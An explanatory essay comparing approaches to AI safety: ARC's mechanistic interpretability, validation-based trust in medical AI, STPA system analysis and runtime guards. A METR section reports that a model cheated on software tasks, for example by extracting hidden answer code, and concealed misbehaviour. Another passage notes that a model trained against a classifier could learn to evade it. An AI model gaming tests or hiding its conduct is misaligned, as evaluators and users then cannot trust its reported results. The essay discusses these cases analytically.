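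Watching a network's training may be essential, as well as convenient, for understanding its mechanism. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could end up scrambled this way, having all of them wouldn't be enough to recover the mechanism.

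#### What ARC's explanation would leave out

ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations. It contrasts its goal, a full understanding that an algorithm can use, with the partial human understanding that most interpretability researchers want. Such an explanation might give an excellent estimate of how often a lending model goes wrong and still be useless to a refused applicant until someone translated the relevant part. Explainability requires an account that a person can use, so ARC's programme could succeed completely and deliver reliability assessment and safety without explainability.

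Understanding the mechanism also can't show what inputs a model will get. ARC acknowledges that nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework or relationships, so it plans to learn this from data. The operational profile is therefore as necessary here as it was for the underwater robot.

*Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 by the group's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation regularly does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the similar assumption that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The second bet, which the director considers less than 50% likely to be right, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than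 training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

### Ambitious and modest aims

Researchers who study large language models directly have made progress but are still far from a complete account. A single unit in a network often responds to many unrelated ideas. To separate them, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a combination of a few *features*. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

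Anthropic has also traced how some features activate others. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which helps activate "Austin". When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of these chains, mostly by hand, but he expected a model to contain millions.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The autoencoders' features did worse than a *linear probe*, a much simpler detector that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal signals, particularly on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. Later that year, it shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress.

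The DeepMind result is evidence against one tool on one kind of task, and doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. But it suffices to show that developers can build a useful detector without knowing how the model works, which weakens the argument that they must fully understand a model before they can make it safe.

ARC's director also acknowledges that such an account is far off. A researcher can give the language model GPT-5.6 a set of random maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number from how the model works.

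| Property | What full understanding would give | What partial understanding gives now |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | A true account of any output, if someone can put it in usable terms | Accounts of some outputs, such as the answer about Dallas |
| Reliability | An error rate for any known mix of inputs | Guarantees for tiny networks, and ideas about where to test larger ones |
| Safety | The conditions that would lead to any specified harmful output | Some harmful tendencies, which developers can then try to remove |

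A partial map of a model's features can be enough to show that the model has a dangerous tendency, because a researcher needs to find it only once. Showing that the model has no such tendency requires knowing what the map leaves out. If Anthropic had found 30 million of a billion features, and a dangerous one was as likely as any other to be among them, the chance of having found it would be 3%. Researchers can improve those odds by searching for particular dangers, but only for dangers they have already thought of.

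Supporters of the ambitious aim also worry that developers might detect a dangerous model but have no good way to fix it. This could happen if existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which ARC's director thinks has a 20–30% chance of happening. A mechanistic estimate of how often the model would cause harm could help, because developers could train the model to reduce the estimate even if they had never seen the harm occur.

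The modest aims have much better support for the safety decisions developers face today, because their methods already work on real models. *Returning to ARC* itself presents ARC's approach as a backup plan in case more conventional methods fail. That is a good reason for some researchers to pursue it, but it doesn't justify judging a current model safer on the basis of an understanding nobody has yet.

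### Which outputs are harmful

Understanding a network completely would not be enough to determine which of its outputs matter, because that depends on the setting, as it did for the X-ray program at the two hospitals. Suppose the network that picks the largest number is reading temperature sensors in a chemical plant that has to shut down at 23. If it outputs 22 when the highest reading is 23, the plant keeps running, whereas the same mistake in a charity auction would cost the charity a pound.

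Under ARC's plan, someone must supply this judgement as a mathematical function that scores how good outputs are. In its overview, ARC calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. One idea is to have the AI follow the user's current preferences and, on hard questions, defer to what the user would conclude later. Developers would then have to distinguish an AI that improves users' situation from one that only persuades them their situation has improved.

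In the simplest version of the plan, a group of language models classifies each output as catastrophic or not. ARC would then estimate how often this classifier flags an output as catastrophic. Suppose the estimate is correct, at one in a million, but the classifier recognises only half of all catastrophes. The true rate is then two in a million, and further work on the mechanism would not reveal the difference. Training the model to lower the estimate could make matters worse, because a model more capable than the classifier might learn to produce the kinds of catastrophe that the classifier misses.

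## The view that tested systems need no explanation

Researchers are still far from a complete account of how a large network works, and some think that the people who use AI systems can do without one. In their view, users should trust a system because it has done well in rigorous tests. They would base the framework on evidence of reliability and safety, and treat explanation as a tool for developers at most.

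### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The best argument for this view comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have sometimes led to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

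*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) applies this argument to AI. It argues that the only acceptable way to assess a model's performance and biases is rigorous validation, meaning tests of how well the system performs for its intended users. It acknowledges that explanations can help developers, and argues that developers should be open enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

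Insisting on explanations can also lead to more deaths if the interpretable model is less accurate. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to critics who say that favouring interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice". Suppose a black-box model misses 2 of every 100 pneumonia cases and an interpretable one misses 5. Among 1,000 patients with pneumonia, the interpretable model misses 50, which is 30 more than the black-box model. It is the better choice only if its interpretability helps doctors catch more than 30 of those 50, assuming they catch none of the black-box model's misses. One reply in the paper is that clinicians may prefer the interpretable system anyway. That preference matters if they would ignore the black-box model, but it doesn't prevent the 30 extra misses.

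### Trusting the process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanations can't provide the trust people want from them. A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second algorithm, such as one that draws a heat map over an X-ray. A doctor who trusts the classifier because of the heat map is relying on that second algorithm, which may be just as opaque to her and may leave out something important. Explaining the second algorithm with a third would raise the same problem again.

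Durán and Jongsma propose *computational reliabilism*. In philosophy, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust a thermometer this way without knowing how it works. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if there is good evidence, from outside the algorithm, that it reliably gives correct results.

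Their objection to post-hoc explanations is a good one, especially when the explanations are for individual patients. A heat map may show that one part of the lung raised the score without showing what the model responded to there, so the doctor has to guess. The objection is much weaker against a model that people can read directly, because no second algorithm is needed to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability can justify believing a result, but they call it "necessary but not sufficient" for justifying what a physician does about it. Someone still has to consider what would be best for the patient.

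In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose that independent bodies test high-risk systems before and after deployment, with publicly funded datasets to help smaller companies take part. Strict liability for failures would give developers a further reason to test well. They argue that validation is more practical than explanation when a model is too complex to explain at reasonable cost, and that a misleading explanation can make people trust bad advice without checking it.

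They warn, however, that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and they would require developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefits are significant. Their argument is about policy and includes no experiment comparing the two approaches.

### A hospital alarm that gives no reasons

Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, is an example of relying on validation instead of explanation. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who helped build and evaluate the system, decided not to try to explain its deep-learning model (*The Human Body is a Black Box*, 2020). Experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis, and hospitals are supposed to treat it in a standard way whatever its cause, so an explanation seemed less useful than good local evidence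 that the model worked.

The model calculates a risk score every hour for each adult patient in the emergency department. A specialist nurse watches the scores on a tablet and phones the responsible doctor about any patient at high risk, and the doctor decides whether to treat. At the chosen threshold, only about 20% of the patients flagged as high risk turn out to have sepsis, so the system depends on doctors rejecting most of its warnings. The nurse's call was meant to make this many false alarms tolerable. An earlier alert system had sent more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications.

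The team tested the model on past patients it had set aside, and then on six months of later emergency visits. The AUC, the measure used for the ventilator models, was 0.88 on the first set and 0.94 on the second. For three months before the launch, only four clinical experts who had helped design the system had access to it. The team also registered a clinical trial, appointed an outside safety board and discussed switching the system off if it didn't meet its targets. It gave staff a one-page sheet in the style of a drug label, with warnings that the model's scores come without reasons and that nobody had tested it in intensive care.

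This account provides much more than a good accuracy figure, and it shows that a hospital can introduce an unexplained model responsibly. But it was published before the trial's results, so it isn't evidence that the model helped patients.

Nurses also brought reasons back into the process when they started reading the patient's record before phoning a doctor, so that they could answer questions. The design team had not planned this. Sendak and colleagues conclude that the model's outputs don't need explanations but clinical decisions do, and that connecting the outputs to the decisions takes considerable work.

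That work is possible because a doctor makes the decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### The model that thought asthma was protective

Critics of this view usually cite a pneumonia study from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

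A less accurate model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The doctors on the project thought this pattern was probably present in the data. Hospitals considered asthma a serious risk and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also noticed breathing problems and sought help sooner.

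A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial. They knew several ways to correct for asthma, but couldn't tell what else the networks might have got wrong. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so looked safer than they were.

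The researchers saw the asthma pattern in readable models and inferred that the neural networks had learned it too. Later accounts often change this. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites the case as a demonstration that a black-box model learned the pattern. The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a fault, but not that anyone found one inside a neural network.

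#### Why more test data would not have helped

Developers usually test a model on *held-out data*, records from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care, but 25% would die if sent home.

1. The training records show that 5% of these patients died, because nearly all of them got intensive care. The model learns to predict 5%.
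2. The held-out patients went to the same hospitals and got the same care, so about 5% of them died too.
3. The prediction matches the outcome, and the test counts the model as accurate.
4. The hospital then uses the prediction to choose who goes home. The figure it needs for that is 25%, but the records contain almost no patients with asthma who went home.

The test would even favour the dangerous model. If a share p of patients die and a model gives each of them a risk of q, its average squared error is:

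p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

When p is 5%, a model that predicts 5% has an error of 0.0475. A model that predicts 25% has an error of 0.0875 and looks much worse, even though 25% is the right figure for deciding who can safely go home.

More records of the same kind would make the wrong figure more precise. Data from other hospitals would help only if those hospitals treated asthma differently. A silent trial, in which the model makes predictions that nobody acts on, would have the same problem because patients would still get their usual care.

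A supporter of validation can fairly reply that the researchers tested the model for the wrong task. Caruana agrees that the pattern isn't wrong in itself. An insurer predicting deaths under normal care should use it, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. Yet this reply weakens the case for relying on reliability alone, because the model reliably predicted what happened under existing care. Someone had to notice that the hospital needed to answer a different question, and in this case they noticed by reading a rule.

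### Building models that people can read

According to Durán and Jongsma, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would exclude black boxes from sensitive fields such as medicine. The alternative is to build a readable model from the start. This avoids having to trust a second algorithm to explain an unreadable one, but it may reduce accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues later found that the cost can be very small. They returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 items of information about each, and built a model that adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

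log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a graph showing how one item, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers ten pairs of items that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. A doctor can therefore inspect the whole model as 56 pictures. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a common black-box method. Caruana says it is as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

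The asthma pattern was easy to see in the new model, as were similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original study had missed. The researchers could delete a misleading graph or redraw it. They don't report how the repaired model scored, but its score on held-out data would probably fall slightly, for the reason given above.

This strongly supports trying a readable model first, especially when the data is a table of medical measurements, but it doesn't justify excluding black boxes everywhere. In the ventilator study, the network's AUC was almost 0.1 higher than that of the best readable model the team tried, and a gap like that could matter a great deal to patients.

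Reading a model's graphs also has limits. The graphs show what the model has learned, but a person still has to recognise that a pattern is dangerous. The asthma rule was easy to spot because most people would question it. A second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts whether patients will soon return to hospital, has more than 4,000 terms. They examined its predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model.

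### What a trial would have cost

A trial that used the model to decide who went home could have revealed the fault, because some patients with asthma would have lost their usual care. Whether the researchers noticed would depend on which results they examined.

Suppose the model decides for 1,000 patients and doctors decide for another 1,000, with 50 asthma patients in each group. On the invented figures above, the model's group has about 10 extra deaths. In the real dataset about 11% of patients died, so each group would have around 109 deaths anyway, and the difference between two such groups often exceeds 10 by chance. The trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm in the overall death rate, and a trial of that size would involve about 160 extra deaths among people with asthma.

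If the researchers compared the asthma patients separately, they would have a good chance of finding the problem with just 50 in each group, though about 10 patients would die as a result. But they would have to think of asthma first, and reading the rule drew attention to it. If the model also saved 10 other patients, the overall death rates would be the same.

Doctors might also overrule the model and admit the patients with asthma. That would protect those patients but hide the fault, which could cause deaths years later if doctors came to rely on the model.

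Drug trials can also harm participants. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The organisers stopped it early because cancer and death were more common among people taking the supplements than in the comparison group. The trial was worth running because the supplements had seemed promising and nobody had a less harmful way to find out whether they worked. Anyone could find the danger in the pneumonia model by reading one line, and after that it would be indefensible to send asthma patients home to measure the effect. Caruana and colleagues say more generally that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better training data.

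The analogy with drugs therefore supports a stricter rule than the one people often use it to defend. Drug trials test what happens when doctors give the drug, so the equivalent for AI is a trial of what happens when people act on the model's output. High accuracy on old records is much weaker evidence. Drug developers also do laboratory and animal tests before exposing patients to risk, and inspecting a model can serve the same purpose at very little cost.

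Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, say that the benefits of explanation still need to be proven in practice, and that an explanation may not be worth providing once a model has been shown to work well enough. But they add that it may be difficult to test medical AI satisfactorily before using it on patients. That difficulty is a good reason to examine how a model works before using it if it could lead a hospital to withhold care. Extensive testing could reasonably be enough for a model like Sepsis Watch, which mostly prompts a doctor to take another look.

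### Reasons owed to a person

A patient who asks why she is being sent home may want to check that the hospital recorded her asthma, or to point out that she lives alone. Telling her that the model performed perfectly in a trial of thousands of patients wouldn't help her do either.

Evidence from a trial is sometimes a good enough reason for a decision. A doctor can recommend lithium by saying that it has helped many people with the same condition, and the patient can accept or refuse it. A person who is refused a hospital bed or a loan has no such choice, so they have a stronger claim to know which facts counted against them and how to challenge a mistake. The EU's legal right to an explanation protects this kind of claim for some decisions. The claim doesn't require a full account of how the model works, and it doesn't weaken as the model becomes more accurate.

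## The view that safety belongs to the whole system

Specialists in system safety think that neither testing a model nor examining its inner workings will prevent enough accidents, because many accidents come from how the parts of a system work together. They would build the framework around the harm they want to prevent and trace everything that could contribute to it, including the AI model, other software, operators, managers and regulators.

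### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety and reliability are different properties and that neither guarantees the other. A component can meet its requirements perfectly and still cause an accident if those requirements specify dangerous behavior.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose software had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded on the way down. Engineers expected this, but it wasn't in the software's requirements. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, suggest that the omission may be because the software wasn't supposed to be running then. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated a false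 signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The legs and the software both behaved as specified. More reliable sensors would have sent the same signals, and a backup copy of the software would have responded the same way.

A component can also fail without causing harm, for instance if its designers ensured that it fails into a safe state. People can even prevent an accident by being unreliable. Leveson notes that operators have often averted accidents by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the circumstances, whereas operators contributed to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island by following their training.

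Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. Strengthening a pressure tank makes it burst less often, but it may then burst at a higher pressure and do more damage. Suppose a weak tank bursts once in 100 years and injures one person, while a strong one bursts once in 200 years and injures five. The strong tank is twice as reliable but causes 2.5 times as many injuries per year. The probabilistic approach to safety can account for this by multiplying the chance of each failure by its severity, but it is harder to apply to the spacecraft, where no component failed.

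### Looking for unsafe control actions

Leveson's alternative is to treat safety as a problem of control. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on some process and receives feedback about it. An accident can happen if the controller's action is wrong for the actual state of the process. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for such actions in four steps:

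1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the whole system could lead to them. For the lander, the loss is the spacecraft and the hazard is reaching the surface too fast.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they get.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. Shutting down the engines is safe after landing and unsafe before it.
4. Work out why an unsafe action might occur. Here, false signals from the legs reach software that is already running.

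The third step applies even when nothing is broken. In slides on the method, Thomas (2013) lists four ways a control action can be hazardous. The controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Thomas adds that accidents often happen when the controller has an incorrect model of the process, as when the lander's software registered a landing that hadn't happened.

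#### A hiking app

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied a modified version of STPA to an assistant that runs inside ChatGPT and recommends hiking trails using information from a trail database. With help from a language model, they identified 20 types of stakeholder, 145 losses they might suffer and 1,159 hazards, which were then merged into 50.

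One hazard they say they wouldn't otherwise have anticipated was recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Suppose a user asks for a dog-friendly trail nearby. The database is accurate and the model summarises it correctly, so every component works as intended, as with the lander. But a storm is coming, and no part of the app checks the weather.

If the developers add a storm warning, that warning becomes a control action, and it can be unsafe in all four ways. These examples are invented:

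| Problem | How the storm warning becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| Not given | The forecast service is offline, and the app recommends the trail as usual |
| Unsafe when given | The app tells hikers to turn back across a river that has flooded |
| Badly timed | The warning arrives after the hikers have passed the last shelter |
| Stopped too soon | The app cancels the warning when the rain stops, although the river is still rising |

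*From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, describes each unsafe action by its controller, the action itself, what is wrong with it, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances matter because a warning that comes too late for hikers beyond the shelter might be safe for those still in the car park. In the last step, the analyst might discover that the app assumes everyone sets off at the time they planned, so it has the wrong position for anyone who left early.

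Hong and colleagues analysed data scientists' decisions to change the app's language model or its instructions, rather than a storm warning. The analysis showed that someone might install a new version without checking how it works with the trail database. It also exposed a weakness in their own design that a test of the language model's answers would have missed. The design included a dashboard for spotting problems, but nothing to ensure that an operator looked at it regularly or kept looking after too many notifications.

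The example shows that STPA can suggest useful questions about an AI product, but Hong and colleagues didn't check the hazards against what later went wrong in use. They also list 50 hazards, far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. Some entries, such as the lack of a dashboard, look more like missing safeguards than dangerous states.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This is encouraging, but Leveson and Thomas promote the method. Hong and colleagues say that STPA still takes too much time and expertise for most software teams. Both claims could be true, because most of those teams currently do no hazard analysis. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that STPA and related methods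 draw attention to oversight problems that model evaluations don't reveal, though they accept that other analysts might identify different problems.

### Guarding a component that nobody fully understands

Once engineers have found a dangerous action, they have to prevent it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two ways to do this. Under the *trustworthiness* perspective, engineers try to make the AI component itself good enough to rely on, through careful training, testing and restrictions. Under the *dependability* perspective, they assume that the component will sometimes go wrong and surround it with simpler safeguards, called *guards*, that check its behaviour and intervene when necessary.

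They describe a spectrum between the two but prefer the dependability end. They argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component works, as well as test results, to justify very high confidence in it. They consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, so they want the safety argument to depend on the guards as much as possible.

Suppose an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A conventional navigation system can track the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it is about to leave. These systems work the same way whether the AI turned towards the boundary because of a gust of wind, a bad map or a quirk of its training. Engineers still have to show that the area is suitable, because even if these systems never fail, they don't protect people inside it.

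#### When the guard also needs AI

Guards are much harder to build for a self-driving car. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but the check requires the positions of surrounding objects, and the car usually relies on machine learning to find them.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never worked out her path. A guard that checks the car's plans against the same faulty model of the road can approve a fatal manoeuvre.

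A simpler emergency-braking system could use separate sensors and conventional software, but it would deal mainly with collisions ahead, and it might brake so abruptly or so often that people wouldn't accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an intermediate layer, a second AI system that perceives the road differently and avoids trouble earlier, so that the emergency brakes are rarely needed. Nuclear plants similarly have a limiting system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown. However, both AI systems may misread the same unusual scene, and there is no feasible way to prove that their mistakes are independent.

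#### Removing the hazard instead

Other supporters of the whole-system view are less keen on guards. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe, and would rather eliminate hazards or simplify the design. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, partly melting the core.

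Bloomfield and Rushby give an example that should satisfy both sides. An autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own isolated track doesn't need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic. Changing the task like this seems better than adding another guard when designers can do it, but they can't for a car that has to use public roads.

### What has to be understood

The whole-system view changes which parts someone has to explain. For the drone, engineers must understand how the navigation system finds its position, how the guidance system takes control, and why staying inside the area prevents harm. They don't need to know why the AI chose a particular route. Explaining these parts is much easier than giving the mechanistic account of a neural network that ARC wants, because people designed the guards and can read the design.

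*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of work on systems that use machine learning, found that the smallest unit of analysis in every STPA study it examined was a whole component. The analysts considered how a learned component might affect the rest of the system, but not how it computed its output. The survey calls this a gap and proposes a more detailed method, so not everyone who uses STPA agrees that the inside of the model can be ignored.

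How much they can ignore depends on the guard. If it uses machine learning to perceive the road, engineers need some reason to trust that model. Bloomfield and Rushby list explanations as one way to reduce how much trust it requires. If the guard is a person, such as a doctor receiving a Sepsis Watch warning, an explanation might affect how many of the model's mistakes that person catches.

Accident investigators still need logs, as they do under EASA's guidance. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating these logs as critical. They cite how hard it was to prove faults in Horizon, the British Post Office accounting software at the centre of a scandal over miscarriages of justice. A guard also does little for a refused loan applicant who has a right to an explanation.

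### Whether a model can be safe by itself

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, whether an AI model is safe depends on where and how people use it. Their main concern is deliberate misuse.

A phishing email might ask an employee to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. Its text could be identical to that of a genuine email from a colleague, and only the attachment is malicious. A language model asked to write the text has no access to the attachment, so it lacks the information it needs to refuse. It would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it never writes a phishing email. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

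The argument is strong for phishing, because a more capable model would still not have the missing information. It is weaker for content that is harmful in any context, and Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children. They also say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse, and that testing and adjusting models is still useful.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is hard to dispute as practical advice, and it is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Training a model to refuse some requests can make a product safer, but how much harm this prevents depends on the product, so the model's refusal rate doesn't measure the product's safety.

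### One model, three scores

A reliability figure also depends on what the assessor counts as a failure, which is something outside the model. An evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how much this can matter. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

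The model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

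| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest estimate is at least 23 times the shortest, although all three come from the same model and the same attempts. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

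As a simpler example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Its failure rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the assessor leaves those attempts out (40 of 80), and 40% if cheating counts as success. The effect on METR's estimate was larger partly because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks.

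The right way to score cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A company that plans to let the model write software unsupervised should count cheating as failure. It might treat cheating as worse than an ordinary failure, because code that passes its tests by a trick is harder to notice than code that doesn't run, and may reach customers.

The evaluation also supports part of Cullen's reply. METR reports that the model tended to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour. These tendencies would be concerning in many settings, so it makes sense for developers to look for them in the model and try to reduce them. But METR thinks the rate of cheating may also depend on the instructions and the wording of the tasks, which are part of the setting.

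### Harms that nobody had specified

Reliability engineers can reply that all these examples show only that someone wrote a bad specification. Bloomfield and Rushby's own definitions support this reply. They define a failure as a departure from either a system's specification or what people implicitly expect of it, and they count design mistakes as faults. By that definition, the Mars Polar Lander did fail, because everyone expected it to land, and the missing requirement was the fault.

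The same reply applies to another of Leveson's examples, a chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals while releasing toxic material. If engineers add "release no toxic material" to the plant's requirements, the plant counts as unreliable as well as unsafe, and they can estimate how often it breaks the new requirement. Similarly, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if the specification forbids cheating, though the interval is still wide.

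So the disagreement is partly about words, at least for harms that someone has already identified. Leveson could fairly answer that finding these harms is most of the work, and that STPA was designed to do it. A harm that nobody had written down is a more serious test of the reply.

Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents in which, according to the City of San Francisco, robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. If a company had defined failure as a collision or an injury, a taxi that blocked a fire engine for ten minutes would have counted as completing a normal trip. Even though everyone implicitly expects a car to let a fire engine pass, the company would not have been counting those cases, so its failure rate would have been too low by an unknown amount. A better specification would correct the figure only after somebody noticed the problem.

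Sometimes people could have noticed a hazard earlier. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within a day of its release malicious users had taught it to post racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this. They suggest looking for such hazards by asking how a careless or malicious person might behave in a similar situation. Hong and colleagues agree that developers often call a harm unforeseeable when they hadn't looked for it. This is probably true of Tay, though it is much easier to say so afterwards.

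In another San Francisco accident, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi then dragged them for several yards. A better list of harms wouldn't have been enough here, because any sensible specification would already forbid dragging a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of test cases would have included someone being thrown under the wheels, so the gap was in the situations the engineers had considered. STPA might have led an analyst to ask what the taxi should do after a collision it didn't cause, but the method doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask.

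Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking during use for early warnings of harms that engineers missed. A car's safety case might include the claim that the car keeps at least one metre from pedestrians. If cars often come closer, something is wrong with them or with the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend planning how to recover and learn from failures, but acknowledge that this doesn't directly apply where a single failure would be irreversible.

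## Do explanations find faults that testing misses?

Testers don't write tests for dangers they haven't thought of, so even a long test plan can miss a serious fault. Explanations might help reveal such faults. The usual example is the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, which researchers noticed by reading a rule. But that rule came from a model simple enough to read. To understand a neural network, people have to rely on post-hoc explanations or tools that examine its internal activity, and the evidence that these expose faults is much weaker.

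The answer also depends on what counts as testing. Besides held-out tests, there are targeted tests, which change part of an input and check whether the output changes. For example, a tester might erase the scanner's label from the corner of an X-ray. Many faults that held-out tests miss would show up in a targeted test if somebody thought to run it. An explanation method therefore has to do better than both kinds of test.

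### What importance scores leave out

*Feature attribution* gives each input a score for its contribution to an output, as in the ventilator study's ranking. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that two common inferences from these scores are invalid for a large class of methods. We can't conclude from a positive score that raising the input would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the input makes no difference. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are among the most widely used methods.

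Methods in this class have two properties that sound reasonable. They are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases. They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's score is what it would be if that contribution were the whole model.

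Suppose a lending model has only one input, the applicant's income, and the comparison set has one applicant at each of five incomes. Here are the scores that two such models give, where a higher score makes approval more likely:

| Income | £10,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

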